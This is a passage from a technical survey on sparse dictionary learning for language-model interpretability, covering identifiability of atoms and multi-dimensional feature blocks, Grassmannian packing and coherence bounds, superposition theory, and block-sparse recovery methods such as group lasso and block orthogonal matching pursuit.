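For 768 atoms with 120 active, the total could be as low as 1,077 activations, compared with about $10^{143}$ possible supports. But the general-position requirement is hard to meet. The theorem requires 908 activations on each hyperplane, and any 767 of them must together use all 767 remaining atoms. Each of those atoms must therefore appear in at least 142 of the 908 activations, just below the average of 142.06. A real dataset would have to be large enough to contain such an evenly balanced selection.

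The method does not extend to overcomplete dictionaries. When there are more atoms than dimensions, the atoms other than $d_j$ usually still span the whole space, so an activation without $d_j$ is not confined to a hyperplane. Cohen and Gillis leave the overcomplete case to further work. Hu and Huang's approach, which *BLISS* (Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) restates and extends, has a similar limitation. It fixes the sum of absolute coefficients that each atom may have over the dataset and minimizes the dictionary's volume, $\sqrt{\det(D^\top D)}$. This identifies a complete dictionary if the coefficients are spread out enough, but the volume of an overcomplete dictionary is always zero.

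### An efficient algorithm for overcomplete dictionaries

These theorems guarantee that the answer is unique but don't give a practical way to find it. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, 2013) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that doesn't need repeated supports. It uses pairs of activations that share exactly one atom.

The algorithm links two activations if the absolute value of their inner product exceeds a threshold. When the atoms are nearly orthogonal, linked activations share at least one atom. For each linked pair, the algorithm collects all the activations linked to both and checks whether they are linked to one another. If the pair shares exactly one atom, most of the collected activations contain that atom and are linked. If the pair shares several atoms, the collected activations fall into groups with different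 atoms and many links are missing, so the algorithm discards the pair. From each remaining collection, it takes the leading singular vector as an estimate of the shared atom.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that on the order of $m(\log m + \log d)$ activations suffice. They assume that each support is a uniformly random set of atoms and that the coefficients have mean zero and magnitudes bounded away from zero. These assumptions are statistical, but they do not require the coefficients within an activation to be independent. Some error remains in the estimates however much data is used. If the coefficients are all $+1$ or $-1$, a further regression step makes the recovery exact.

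The table compares the counts, with ten atoms in ten dimensions and five active as an example.

| Result | Dictionary | Activations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein | spark above $2k$ | $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ | 1,512 |
| Hillar and Sommer, same codes for every dictionary | spark above $2k$ | $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ | 317,520 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random coefficients | spark above $2k$ | $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ | 1,512 |
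| Garfinkle and Hillar, with noise | spark above $2k$ | $m(k-1)\binom{m}{k}+m$ | 10,090 |
| Cohen and Gillis | complete | order $d^3/(d-k)^2$ | at least 34 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | overcomplete, nearly orthogonal atoms | order $m(\log m + \log d)$ | unspecified constant |

The efficient algorithm requires extreme sparsity. The number of active atoms must stay below a small constant times the cube root of $m/1536$. For 24,576 atoms this cube root is about 2.5, so the theorem covers at most two active atoms.

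A rough calculation suggests that the limit is not only an artefact of the proof. Two activations with 20 active atoms each have 400 cross-terms in their inner product. If the atoms are random unit vectors in 768 dimensions and the coefficients are $\pm 1$, each term has a typical size of 0.036 and their sum a typical size of 0.72. One shared atom contributes 1. A threshold of 0.5 would link almost half of the pairs that share no atoms. Agarwal and colleagues mention concurrent work by Arora and colleagues that allows denser codes but needs on the order of $m^2$ activations.

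### What intersections recover when atoms come in blocks

Now suppose the atoms form $G$ blocks of width $b$, at most $s$ blocks are active, and all the coordinates of an active block vary. The counterpart of the spark condition is that the atoms in any $2s$ blocks are linearly independent, which requires $2sb \leq d$. In the GPT-2 setting, $2sb = 240$. With $S$ and $S'$ now denoting sets of blocks, the earlier argument again gives $\mathrm{span}(D_S) \cap \mathrm{span}(D_{S'}) = \mathrm{span}(D_{S \cap S'})$.

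Intersecting the spans of all supports that contain block $g$ therefore gives $\mathrm{span}(D_g)$, provided that no other block belongs to all of those supports. For this to hold for every block, each ordered pair of distinct blocks $g$ and $h$ must have some support that contains $g$ but not $h$. This is the singleton intersection property with blocks in place of atoms. Recovery from the covariances of several contexts required a similar condition to exclude some alternative decompositions.

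Further intersections cannot divide the block, because each span either contains all of $\mathrm{span}(D_g)$ or meets it only at the origin. Every intersection is therefore a sum of whole blocks. Sparsity determines the subspace but not its basis, an ambiguity that every block has. It also determines the grouping, since the blocks are the smallest nonzero intersections, and the dimension of each one is the block's width.

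The counting argument carries over as well. Suppose that a competing dictionary $B$ has $G$ blocks of width $b$, any $2s$ of them linearly independent. With more than $(sb-1)\binom{G}{s}$ activations in general position for each support, some $sb$ of them share a competing support, so every span of $D$ equals a span $\mathrm{span}(B_{\pi(S)})$ for some set of blocks $\pi(S)$. Intersecting over all supports that contain $g$ gives

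$$\mathrm{span}(D_g) = \bigcap_{S \ni g} \mathrm{span}(D_S) = \bigcap_{S \ni g} \mathrm{span}(B_{\pi(S)}) = \mathrm{span}(B_T), \qquad T = \bigcap_{S \ni g} \pi(S) .$$

The left side has dimension $b$, so $T$ contains exactly one block. Different blocks of $D$ have different spans, so the two dictionaries consist of the same subspaces. This proof is short because it assumes that the competing blocks are independent. Hillar and Sommer proved the single-atom case without the corresponding assumption.

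The condition on pairs fails when one feature implies another. If a jazz feature is active only when a music feature is, the intersection for jazz is the sum of the two subspaces. The music subspace can still be recovered if music also occurs without jazz, but the jazz direction is then determined only up to adding a multiple of the music direction. Two blocks that are always active together count as one block under the sparsity criterion. Co-occurrence is therefore evidence for a grouping, but it does not distinguish one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that always occur together.

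The coordinates inside a block also have to vary enough. Suppose that the weekday feature takes only seven positions on its circle, possibly with different strengths, so that all its activations lie on seven lines in the plane. Seven atoms, one per weekday, then give a sparser description than two axes spanning the plane, because each activation needs only one nonzero coefficient instead of the usual two. General position excludes this case because it requires that no two activations of the feature be parallel. If the feature filled its circle continuously, no finite set of atoms could represent every activation exactly with one coefficient each, though a large enough set could do so with small errors.

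### Repeated supports at the scale of a language model

In the GPT-2 setting, grouping reduces the number of possible supports from about $10^{328}$ to about $7 \times 10^{53}$. If all supports were equally likely, this would still be too many to expect two of the 300 million training tokens to share one. The tokens form $4.5 \times 10^{16}$ pairs, and the expected number of pairs with the same support would be about $6 \times 10^{-38}$.

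Real supports are far from equally likely, because text is repetitive. But for the expected number of repeated supports to reach even one, they would have to be as concentrated as if every token drew its 20 blocks from the same 66. Even then, detecting a shared span would take at least 121 activations with the same support, because any 120 activations lie in some 120-dimensional subspace.

Runs of 20 neighbouring blocks in a cyclic order would give 4,096 supports with the required property, which is a manageable number. With 121 activations for each, they would take 495,616 tokens. But the counting proof requires more than $8 \times 10^{55}$ activations per support, because it allows for the worst possible competing dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar note that fewer activations give the same conclusion with some probability, as in the birthday problem. In their simulations with small families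 of supports, success was nearly certain with a small fraction of the activations the proof requires. How many activations are necessary is an open question.

Single blocks occur often enough. An average block is active on about 1.5 million of the 300 million tokens, and two random tokens share at least one block about 9% of the time. An algorithm would have to use these partial overlaps, as the clustering method does for single atoms. This is harder with blocks because a shared plane contributes to the inner product of two activations in proportion to the cosine of the angle between their positions in that plane. If the positions are at right angles, the contribution is zero and the inner product does not reveal the overlap.

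### Identifiable features in language models

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* stresses that recovering an overcomplete dictionary requires strong structural assumptions, even without noise. *DB-KSVD* (2025), which scales a classical dictionary-learning algorithm to embeddings, says the problem may be identifiable when the codes are sparse, but without a guarantee. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) state the assumptions explicitly and derive predictions from them.

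Each input's representation is assumed to equal $Az$, where $A$ has $M$ unit-length columns and $z$ is nonnegative with at most $K$ nonzero entries. For some constant $\gamma > 0$, $A$ must also satisfy $\lVert Av \rVert \geq \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every $2K$-sparse $v$, which is a quantitative form of the spark condition. The uniqueness theorem also requires a richness condition. Every set of $K$ features must occur together on some inputs, and the activations of each set must not fit into finitely many smaller subspaces. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary that meets the same requirements and reproduces the representations exactly can use fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer columns needs at least $2K$ active features on some input.

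Richness is an idealisation. It requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, including ones that no text would contain, and no finite set of inputs can satisfy it, because any finite set fits into finitely many lines. But the requirement applies to all possible inputs, so a training sample does not have to contain every combination.

Their second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, is closer to practice. It covers dictionaries with $m < M$ atoms whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all features beyond the $m$ most common. Such a dictionary approximately recovers feature $i$ if $p_i \geq C\,T(m)$, where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. If the probabilities fall as a power law with exponent 2, the guaranteed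 number of features grows like $\sqrt{m}$, so making the dictionary 32 times larger raises that number about 5.7-fold. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

Instead of requiring every combination, this theorem requires that, for each pair of features $i$ and $j$, feature $j$ is inactive with at least some fixed probability when feature $i$ is active. This is a probabilistic version of the condition on ordered pairs of blocks, and it excludes the coordinates of a plane that are always active together. Other assumptions exclude curved features too. The theorem requires the coefficients of each support to have a density that is positive throughout a cube, which points on a circle do not have. Nonnegative codes cannot represent a circle centred on the origin, because the circle contains both $v$ and $-v$. Adding their codes would give a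 nonzero code for the zero vector, which the condition on $A$ forbids.

A third theorem covers features in which a parent is active whenever one of its children is. It guarantees only that the dictionary correctly identifies when each feature is active. The directions remain ambiguous, because the child's direction can include a negative multiple of the parent's, as in the jazz example.

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two text-embedding models with 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts. In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match with cosine at least 0.7 in every larger autoencoder. Between autoencoders trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These matches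 are far above chance in such high dimensions, and the results fit the theory. But agreement between autoencoders does not show that the shared directions are the atoms of the representation, since all of them have the same architecture and a similar objective. The experiments also used embeddings of whole texts, not activations at single tokens.

The guarantee further assumes that the learned dictionary has the same sparsity $K$ as the true one. In one test, a latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the autoencoders grew, then regained accuracy at the largest sizes. The dip vanished when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller autoencoders as many active latents as the largest. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports a synthetic experiment with 128 known features, in which TopK autoencoders recovered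 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents and 23.4% with 50. The right number of active latents for a language model is unknown, and if features have several dimensions, the number of active latents differs from the number of active features.

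## How many subspaces fit in a space of given dimension

Several of the methods described so far work best when atoms or blocks are nearly orthogonal, and interference between active blocks grows with their coherence $\mu$. The blocks can all be exactly orthogonal in a complete dictionary but not in an overcomplete one, where geometry limits how close to orthogonal they can be. This limit applies to every dictionary of a given size, whether a network uses it or an autoencoder learns it.

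### Angles between subspaces

The angle between two lines generalizes to $b$ principal angles between two subspaces of dimension $b$. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions orthogonal to those already chosen in their own subspaces. If the blocks $D_g$ and $D_h$ have orthonormal columns that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $D_g^\top D_h$. Rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change these values. The block coherence $\mu$ is the largest such cosine over all pairs of blocks.

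The chordal distance takes all $b$ angles into account:

$$d_c^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{b} \sin^2\theta_i = b - \lVert D_g^\top D_h \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Chordal distance and coherence can disagree sharply. Two six-dimensional subspaces that share one line and are otherwise orthogonal have a chordal distance of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, close to the maximum of $\sqrt6 \approx 2.45$. Their coherence is 1, the worst possible value.

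The Grassmannian is the set of all $b$-dimensional subspaces of $\mathbb{R}^d$. Conway, Hardin and Sloane, in *Packing Lines, Planes, etc.*, asked how to choose $n$ of these subspaces so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. Their computer searches led them to prefer the chordal distance.

### The simplex and orthoplex bounds

The chordal distance lets us treat subspaces as points on an ordinary sphere. Block $g$ has the projection matrix $P_g = D_g D_g^\top$, and the straight-line distance between two such matrices is $\sqrt2$ times the chordal distance between their blocks. All of these matrices have trace $b$, so subtracting $(b/d)I$ leaves matrices with trace zero and length $\sqrt{b(d-b)/d}$. They lie on a sphere in a space of $(d-1)(d+2)/2$ dimensions, which is 295,295 for $d = 768$. Barg and Nogin use this sphere in *A bound on Grassmannian codes* to limit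 the number of subspaces at a given distance.

Now let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the unit vectors from the centre of the sphere to the $n$ points. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

$$n + \sum_{i \neq j} u_i^\top u_j \geq 0 .$$

The average of $u_i^\top u_j$ over all pairs is therefore at least $-1/(n-1)$, and at least one pair is that close together or closer. In terms of the original subspaces, this is the simplex bound of Conway, Hardin and Sloane:

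$$\min_{g \neq h} d_c^2 \leq \frac{b(d-b)}{d} \cdot \frac{n}{n-1} .$$

Equality holds when the points form a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle. A simplex with $n$ corners needs $n-1$ dimensions, so equality requires $n \leq d(d+1)/2$, or 295,296 subspaces for $d = 768$. Beyond that number, some pair of points must be at most 90 degrees apart as seen from the centre, which gives the orthoplex bound $\min d_c^2 \leq b(d-b)/d$. An arrangement can meet this bound with at most $(d-1)(d+2)$ subspaces, or 590,590 for $d = 768$. At that maximum, the points form a generalised octahedron, with one point at each end of every axis.

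Most points on the sphere do not come from a subspace, so the bounds cannot always be met. *Packing Planes in Four Dimensions and Other Mysteries* reports that 10 planes in four dimensions form a regular simplex, 18 form an orthoplex, and 70 four-dimensional subspaces of $\mathbb{R}^8$ meet the orthoplex bound. These are the largest numbers that the bounds permit. But 10 lines in three dimensions cannot meet the orthoplex bound, and computer experiments strongly suggest that 15 planes in five dimensions cannot meet the simplex bound.

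Packings that meet the simplex bound also cover the space evenly. A fusion frame is a redundant family of subspaces that together cover the space. In the definition that Boufounos, Kutyniok and Rauhut (2011), in *Sparse Recovery from Combined Fusion Frame Measurements*, use, with all weights equal to one, there are positive constants $A$ and $B$ such that for every $x$

$$A\lVert x\rVert^2 \leq \sum_g \lVert P_g x\rVert^2 \leq B\lVert x\rVert^2 .$$

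Their examples include music, where each note occupies the subspace spanned by its fundamental frequency and harmonics, and the subspaces of different instruments may overlap. If the frame bounds $A$ and $B$ are equal, the fusion frame is tight and $\sum_g P_g = (nb/d)I$, which is $32I$ for 4,096 blocks of width six in 768 dimensions. The vectors $u_g$ add up to zero exactly when the frame is tight. *Robust Dimension Reduction, Fusion Frames, and Grassmannian Packings* (2007) proves that a fusion frame whose subspaces are all the same chordal distance apart is tight exactly when that distance equals the simplex bound.

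### The two coherence floors

The simplex bound limits the sum of the squared cosines, and the largest squared cosine is at least their average. For some pair of blocks,

$$\sum_{i=1}^b \cos^2\theta_i \;\geq\; b - \frac{b(d-b)}{d}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1} \;=\; b\,\frac{nb-d}{d(n-1)} .$$

Dividing by $b$ and taking the square root gives the Welch bound for subspaces,

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{nb-d}{d(n-1)}} ,$$

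which for $b = 1$ is the bound for single directions that Welch published in 1974. The GPT-2 dictionary of Dalili and Mahdavi has 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions. As single directions, they give $nb - d = 23{,}808$ and $d(n-1) = 768 \times 24{,}575 = 18{,}873{,}600$. The ratio is 0.00126 and its root is 0.036, so some pair of atoms is at most 88 degrees apart. As 4,096 blocks of width six, the same atoms have the same numerator, but the denominator is $768 \times 4{,}095 = 3{,}144{,}960$. The ratio is 0.00757 and its root is 0.087, an angle of 85 degrees.

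The floor for blocks is almost exactly $\sqrt6$ times as high, although the atoms need not overlap more than before. At the floor, $D_g^\top D_h$ is 0.087 times an orthogonal matrix, and its 36 entries have a root mean square of 0.036. The block coherence is larger because a direction inside a block can combine the overlaps of all six atoms.

Iverson and O (2025), in *Dimension-counting bounds for equi-isoclinic subspaces*, point out that the bound depends on $d$ and $b$ only through their ratio. So 4,096 six-dimensional blocks in 768 dimensions have the same floor as 4,096 lines in 128 dimensions. The number of blocks matters little once there are many. The floor is 0.063 with 256 blocks and 0.087 with 4,096, and it never rises above $\sqrt{b/d} = 0.088$.

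That levelling off makes the Welch bound weak for very large families. *Frame Coherence and Sparse Signal Processing* (2011) gives sharper bounds for this case. For 55 lines in three dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.57, while a bound specific to three dimensions gives 0.93. For general $d$, the paper gives the bound $\mu \geq 1 - 2n^{-1/(d-1)}$. At $d = 768$ this is positive only above $2^{767}$ directions, so it is trivial for dictionaries of any realistic size.

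### Which arrangements reach the floor

A family reaches the floor only if it meets the simplex bound and all principal angles between all its pairs are equal. Subspaces with equal angles in this sense are called equi-isoclinic, and they are the counterpart of lines that all meet at the same angle. They are much rarer than subspaces at equal chordal distance. For the 10 planes in four dimensions, the two squared cosines of every pair add up to 8/9, so reaching the floor of 2/3 would require every squared cosine to be 4/9. But Lemmens and Seidel showed that at most four planes in four dimensions can be equi-isoclinic, so some pair must exceed the floor.

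Four planes in four-dimensional space can reach their coherence floor of 0.58. Four lines in a plane have the same ratio $d/b$ and the same floor, but their lowest possible coherence is 0.71, which occurs when neighboring lines are 45 degrees apart. The ratio therefore determines the floor but not whether any arrangement reaches it.

Iverson and O bound the number of equi-isoclinic subspaces by a dimension count. The projection matrices of such a family are linearly independent, and they also satisfy further linear constraints that involve any three of the subspaces. This gives

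$$n \leq \frac{d(d+1)}{2} - 3\,\frac{b(b+1)}{2} + 3 ,$$

or 295,236 for width six in 768 dimensions. The bound leaves plenty of room for 4,096 blocks, but it can be far from the truth. For width six in 12 dimensions it allows 18 subspaces, and the actual maximum is four.

Calderbank, Thompson and Xie (2013), in *On Block Coherence of Frames*, review a construction that starts with lines in $d/b$ dimensions that reach the Welch bound. Multiplying each entry of a line's unit vector by a $b \times b$ identity matrix turns the vector into a block, and the angles between blocks equal those between the original lines. For the GPT-2 sizes, this would need 4,096 lines in 128 dimensions that reach the bound, and such arrangements exist only for certain sizes. *Totally symmetric Grassmannian codes* (2024) uses symmetry to construct another family of optimal subspaces.

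Coming very close to the floor is easier. Calderbank and colleagues also apply the construction to unions of orthonormal bases, where blocks from the same basis are orthogonal and blocks from different bases overlap by $\sqrt{b/d}$. Complex space of 128 dimensions contains 129 orthonormal bases such that any two vectors from different bases have an overlap of exactly $1/\sqrt{128}$. These are called mutually unbiased bases in quantum information theory. Multiplying each entry by the $3 \times 3$ identity gives three-dimensional subspaces of a complex space of 384 dimensions. Counting each complex dimension as two real ones turns them into six-dimensional subspaces of $\mathbb{R}^{768}$ without changing their angles. The result is 16,512 blocks, about four times as many as in the GPT-2 setting, with a coherence of 0.088, which is less than 2% above the floor for 4,096 blocks.

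When there are few blocks, the Welch bound can be too low. Three planes in five dimensions have a Welch bound of 0.32, but Iverson and O prove that their coherence is at least 1/2. If all three pairs had a coherence below 1/2, the planes would be linearly independent, which requires six dimensions. There are five planes in $\mathbb{R}^5$ with every principal angle between them equal to 60 degrees, so a coherence of 1/2 is attainable. In general, this argument gives $\mu \geq 1/\lfloor d/b \rfloor$. For $d/b = 128$ that is 0.008, well below the Welch bound.

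### Random subspaces and tolerated overlap

Nobody designs the feature subspaces of a language model, so random subspaces are a useful comparison. Calderbank and colleagues study random blocks whose width is a fixed fraction $\beta$ of $d$. If the number of blocks grows only polynomially with $d$, their coherence stays below about $2.3\sqrt\beta$ with probability approaching one, which is within a small factor of the floor. For $\beta = 6/768$ this bound would be 0.20, but the theorem requires the width to grow with $d$. A direct estimate for width six, which treats $D_g^\top D_h$ as a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance $1/768$, gives a larger value.

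| At $d = 768$ | 24,576 directions | 4,096 blocks of width six |
|---|---|---|
| Welch floor | 0.036 | 0.087 |
| Typical random pair | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| Closest random pair | about 0.21 | about 0.28 |

For directions, the typical value is the root mean square cosine. Even a typical pair of random blocks has coherence above the floor, because its six principal angles differ and the coherence depends only on the smallest.

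For a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$ on overlap, the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in $d$ dimensions grows exponentially with $d$. Two random directions have an absolute cosine above $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of $n$ directions has fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so if $n \leq e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, some set of $n$ directions has no overlap above $\varepsilon$. Doubling the dimension squares this bound. At $d = 768$, the bound is about 2,200 directions for a tolerance of 0.2 and about 32 million for 0.3. For 0.1 it is only seven, fewer than the 768 directions in an orthogonal basis, so at this width the bound is useful only if fairly large overlaps are acceptable.

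For blocks of width $b$, the exponent is roughly $(\varepsilon\sqrt d - 2\sqrt b)^2/4$. For fixed width and large $d$, the growth rate is the same as for single directions, but at moderate $d$ the width greatly reduces the number of blocks guaranteed to fit. At a tolerance of 0.5, the guarantee is about 500 million blocks of width six, compared with $7 \times 10^{20}$ directions. This estimate is conservative, since 4,096 random blocks stay within a tolerance of about 0.28.

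### What the theory of superposition proves

Recent theory applies these packings to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, mostly for one-dimensional features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) considers $n$ features that are each 0 or 1, and studies when the readout $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$ is positive for exactly the active features. Here $b$ is a vector of offsets.

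Suppose at most $k$ features are active and all pairs of unit directions have absolute cosine $\mu$. Before the offset, the readout of an inactive feature is at most $k\mu$, and the readout of an active one is at least $1 - (k-1)\mu$. An offset can separate them if $(2k-1)\mu < 1$. Real equiangular tight frames are the arrangements of lines that reach the Welch bound, and for these Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary when $n > d+1$. They show that nearly every direction has enough overlaps of each sign to produce both worst cases. With 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, such a frame would handle any set of 14 active features and fail for some sets of 15.

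For random sets of features, their guarantee allows up to the order of $d/\log n$ active features instead of $\sqrt d$. But at the size of GPT-2, the constants reverse this advantage. If the directions form a tight frame at the Welch floor, their theorem guarantees correct readouts with 90% probability only when fewer than three features are active on average.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Gaussian random dictionary and a harder task, a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of features. The required width is a constant times $k \log n$ when $k$ is small enough compared with $n$. With the threshold midway between the two values it has to separate, the constant is 16 if the expected number of errors must vanish and 8 if every output must be correct with high probability. The constants differ because all the outputs read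 the same vector, so a rare unfavourable draw can cause many errors at once. Optimising the threshold lowers the constants to 4 and 2.

These results assume that a network gives every feature a direction. Guo, Liu and Gore (*Emergent Phases of Superposition*, 2026) trained the toy model on $n = 10{,}000$ equally frequent features, with $k = 50$ active on average. Narrow models barely represented some features, though they always represented more features than they had dimensions. Models represented all the features only above a critical width, which grows like $k \log(n/k)$. When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones took up more space and the critical width rose.

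The Welch and simplex bounds already cover subspaces, but these thresholds and the critical width have proofs only for single directions. One other result extends easily. Shi and colleagues describe the capacity of a feature, which measures the fraction of a dimension that it occupies. For a unit direction $w_i$ it is $1/\sum_j (w_i^\top w_j)^2$, and the capacities of all features add up to at most $d$. For a block with orthonormal atoms, define

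$$C_g = \frac{b^2}{\sum_h \lVert D_g^\top D_h \rVert_F^2} ,$$

where the sum includes $h = g$. A block that is orthogonal to all others has capacity $b$. Let $S = \sum_h P_h$, and assume that the blocks span the space, so $S$ is invertible. The denominator is $\mathrm{tr}(P_g S)$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $b^2 = \mathrm{tr}(P_g)^2 \leq \mathrm{tr}(P_g S)\,\mathrm{tr}(P_g S^{-1})$. Hence $C_g \leq \mathrm{tr}(P_g S^{-1})$, and summing over all blocks gives at most $\mathrm{tr}(S S^{-1}) = d$. With 4,096 blocks in 768 dimensions, the average capacity is at most 0.19 dimensions per block, even though each block has six coordinates.

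### Interference from many blocks at once

Packing bounds limit pairs of subspaces, but interference adds up over all active blocks. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other are as far apart as three lines in a plane can be, but they add up to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that an input with all three features equally active therefore looks the same as an input with none. Similarly, any three of the five planes at 60 degrees in $\mathbb{R}^5$ are linearly dependent.

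In the GPT-2 setting, with 20 active blocks, coordinate vectors of length $t$ and coherence at the floor, the bound $(s-1)\mu t$ on the interference is $1.65t$, which is larger than the signal. Equi-isoclinic blocks reach this bound only if the contributions of the other 19 blocks all point in the same direction. If the directions were random and independent, the squared lengths would add, and the interference would be about $0.38t$.

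For random blocks, the corresponding typical value is almost the same, $0.39t$, although their closest pair overlaps three times as much. An optimal packing therefore mainly improves the worst pairs, which matter only on tokens where both blocks are active.

The Welch bound weights every pair equally, but the harm from overlap between two features depends on how often they are active together. A network can let features that never occur together share directions without interfering, which leaves more room to separate features that often do. An even packing is therefore optimal only if all features are about equally frequent and unrelated. In the toy models that Shi and colleagues survey, correlated features form clusters and cycles instead.

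The weekdays are an extreme case. Seven evenly spaced directions around a circle have a coherence of 0.90 because each is nearly opposite to two others. A dictionary with one atom per weekday is therefore far above its lower bound on coherence of 0.036, however well the network has separated the weekday plane from the other subspaces. Block coherence treats the plane as one unit and measures only that separation, but computing it requires knowing which atoms span the plane.

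## Finding the active subspaces when the groups are known

Suppose we have the dictionary, already sorted into blocks, and want only the support and coordinates of one activation. Finding the support is the hard part, since least squares then gives the coordinates. By the block version of the spark condition, almost every dictionary of width-six blocks in 768 dimensions gives a unique code for up to 64 active blocks, so an activation with 20 active blocks, as in the GPT-2 setting, would normally have only one correct code. Practical methods search for the support with a convex penalty or a greedy rule.

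### The group lasso penalty

The group lasso penalises the lengths $\lVert z_g \rVert$ instead of counting the active blocks. To see how the penalty works, hold every block but $g$ fixed and assume that the atoms in $g$ are orthonormal. Let

$$u_g = D_g^\top \Bigl( x - \sum_{h \neq g} D_h z_h \Bigr)$$

be what the other blocks leave unexplained, in the coordinates of block $g$. The best choice for $z_g$ is then

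$$z_g = \max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda \sqrt{b_g}}{\lVert u_g \rVert}\Bigr)\, u_g .$$

If $u_g$ is shorter than $\lambda\sqrt{b_g}$, the update sets the whole block to zero. Otherwise it shortens the block by $\lambda\sqrt{b_g}$ and keeps its direction. Repeatedly cycling through the blocks with this update solves the full problem. The factor $\sqrt{b_g}$ compensates for width, because random noise has a longer projection onto a wider block.

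The ordinary lasso shrinks each coordinate separately, which changes the vector's direction. For example, a feature at $(0.90, 0.44)$ in its plane is 26 degrees from the first axis. If the lasso takes 0.3 off each coordinate, the result is $(0.60, 0.14)$, at 13 degrees. A group penalty that takes 0.3 off the length gives $(0.63, 0.31)$, still at 26 degrees. This matters for a feature such as the weekday circle, where the angle encodes the day.

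Without noise, we can let $\lambda$ shrink to zero. For blocks of equal width, the group lasso then becomes the mixed-norm program

$$\min_z \sum_g \lVert z_g \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x = \sum_g D_g z_g .$$

### Block orthogonal matching pursuit

The greedy method, block orthogonal matching pursuit, builds the support one block at a time, starting with the residual $r = x$. At each step it computes $\lVert D_g^\top r \rVert$ for every block, adds the block with the largest value to the support, and refits $x$ by least squares on all the blocks chosen so far. The new residual, $x$ minus this fit, is orthogonal to every chosen block, so the method never picks a block twice.

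*Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei, 2009) compared block orthogonal matching pursuit with the ordinary version, which picks single atoms, on random Gaussian dictionaries. One test had 100 blocks of width four in 40 dimensions, and another had 20 blocks of width eight in 80 dimensions. The block version recovered the signal much more often, and making the atoms inside each block orthonormal helped a little more. The block version also clearly outperformed the mixed-norm program. The coordinates in these tests were Gaussian, so some active blocks were much stronger than others. This may have favoured the greedy method, which can remove the strong blocks first.

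### Why low coherence is enough

Eldar and colleagues prove that, if the atoms inside each block are orthonormal, both methods recover every noiseless signal with $s$ active blocks when

$$s < \frac{1}{2}\Bigl(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Bigr), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad (2s-1)\mu < 1 .$$

Their own formula looks different because they divide the coherence by the block width.

For the greedy method, the interference bound explains the condition. Let block 1 be the active block with the longest coordinate vector, and let $t$ be that length. The other $s-1$ active blocks can reduce its score by at most $(s-1)\mu t$, and all $s$ together can give an inactive block $h$ a score of at most $s\mu t$:

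$$\lVert D_1^\top x \rVert \geq t - (s-1)\mu t, \qquad \lVert D_h^\top x \rVert \leq s \mu t .$$

If $(2s-1)\mu < 1$, the first number exceeds the second, so the highest score belongs to an active block, though not necessarily to block 1. After the refit, the residual is still a combination of the active blocks, with new coordinates, so the same comparison applies. The residual is zero after at most $s$ steps. The blocks' strengths can differ by any factor, because each step only has to find one active block.

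For the mixed-norm program, suppose that another code also reproduces $x$ and uses some inactive blocks. We can approximate the contribution of each inactive block as closely as possible with the active blocks. The coordinates this takes have a total length of at most

$$\frac{s\mu}{1-(s-1)\mu}$$

times the length of the coordinates they replace, and the condition makes this factor smaller than one. Making the replacement everywhere gives back the true code, because the atoms of the active blocks are linearly independent. The true code therefore has a smaller total length than any competitor.

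Eldar and colleagues also analyse a greedy variant that needs less computation because it skips the refit and subtracts only the projection onto the newest block. Under the same condition, it picks an active block at every step, and the squared length of the residual falls by at least a fraction $(1-(s-1)\mu)/s$ each time. With six active blocks and a coherence of 0.087, the residual's squared length falls by at least 9% per step.

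### How few blocks the guarantee covers

No dictionary can have a coherence below the Welch floor, which limits what the condition can guarantee. The table compares the limits for the GPT-2 sizes, at the sparsity Dalili and Mahdavi used in their experiments.

| At $d = 768$ | 24,576 single atoms | 4,096 blocks of width six |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence floor | 0.036 | 0.087 |
| Guaranteed at the floor | 14 atoms | 6 blocks (36 coordinates) |
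| Guaranteed for a random dictionary | 2 atoms | 2 blocks (12 coordinates) |
| Unique code for almost every dictionary | 384 atoms | 64 blocks (384 coordinates) |
| Used in the experiments | 120 latents | 20 blocks (120 coordinates) |

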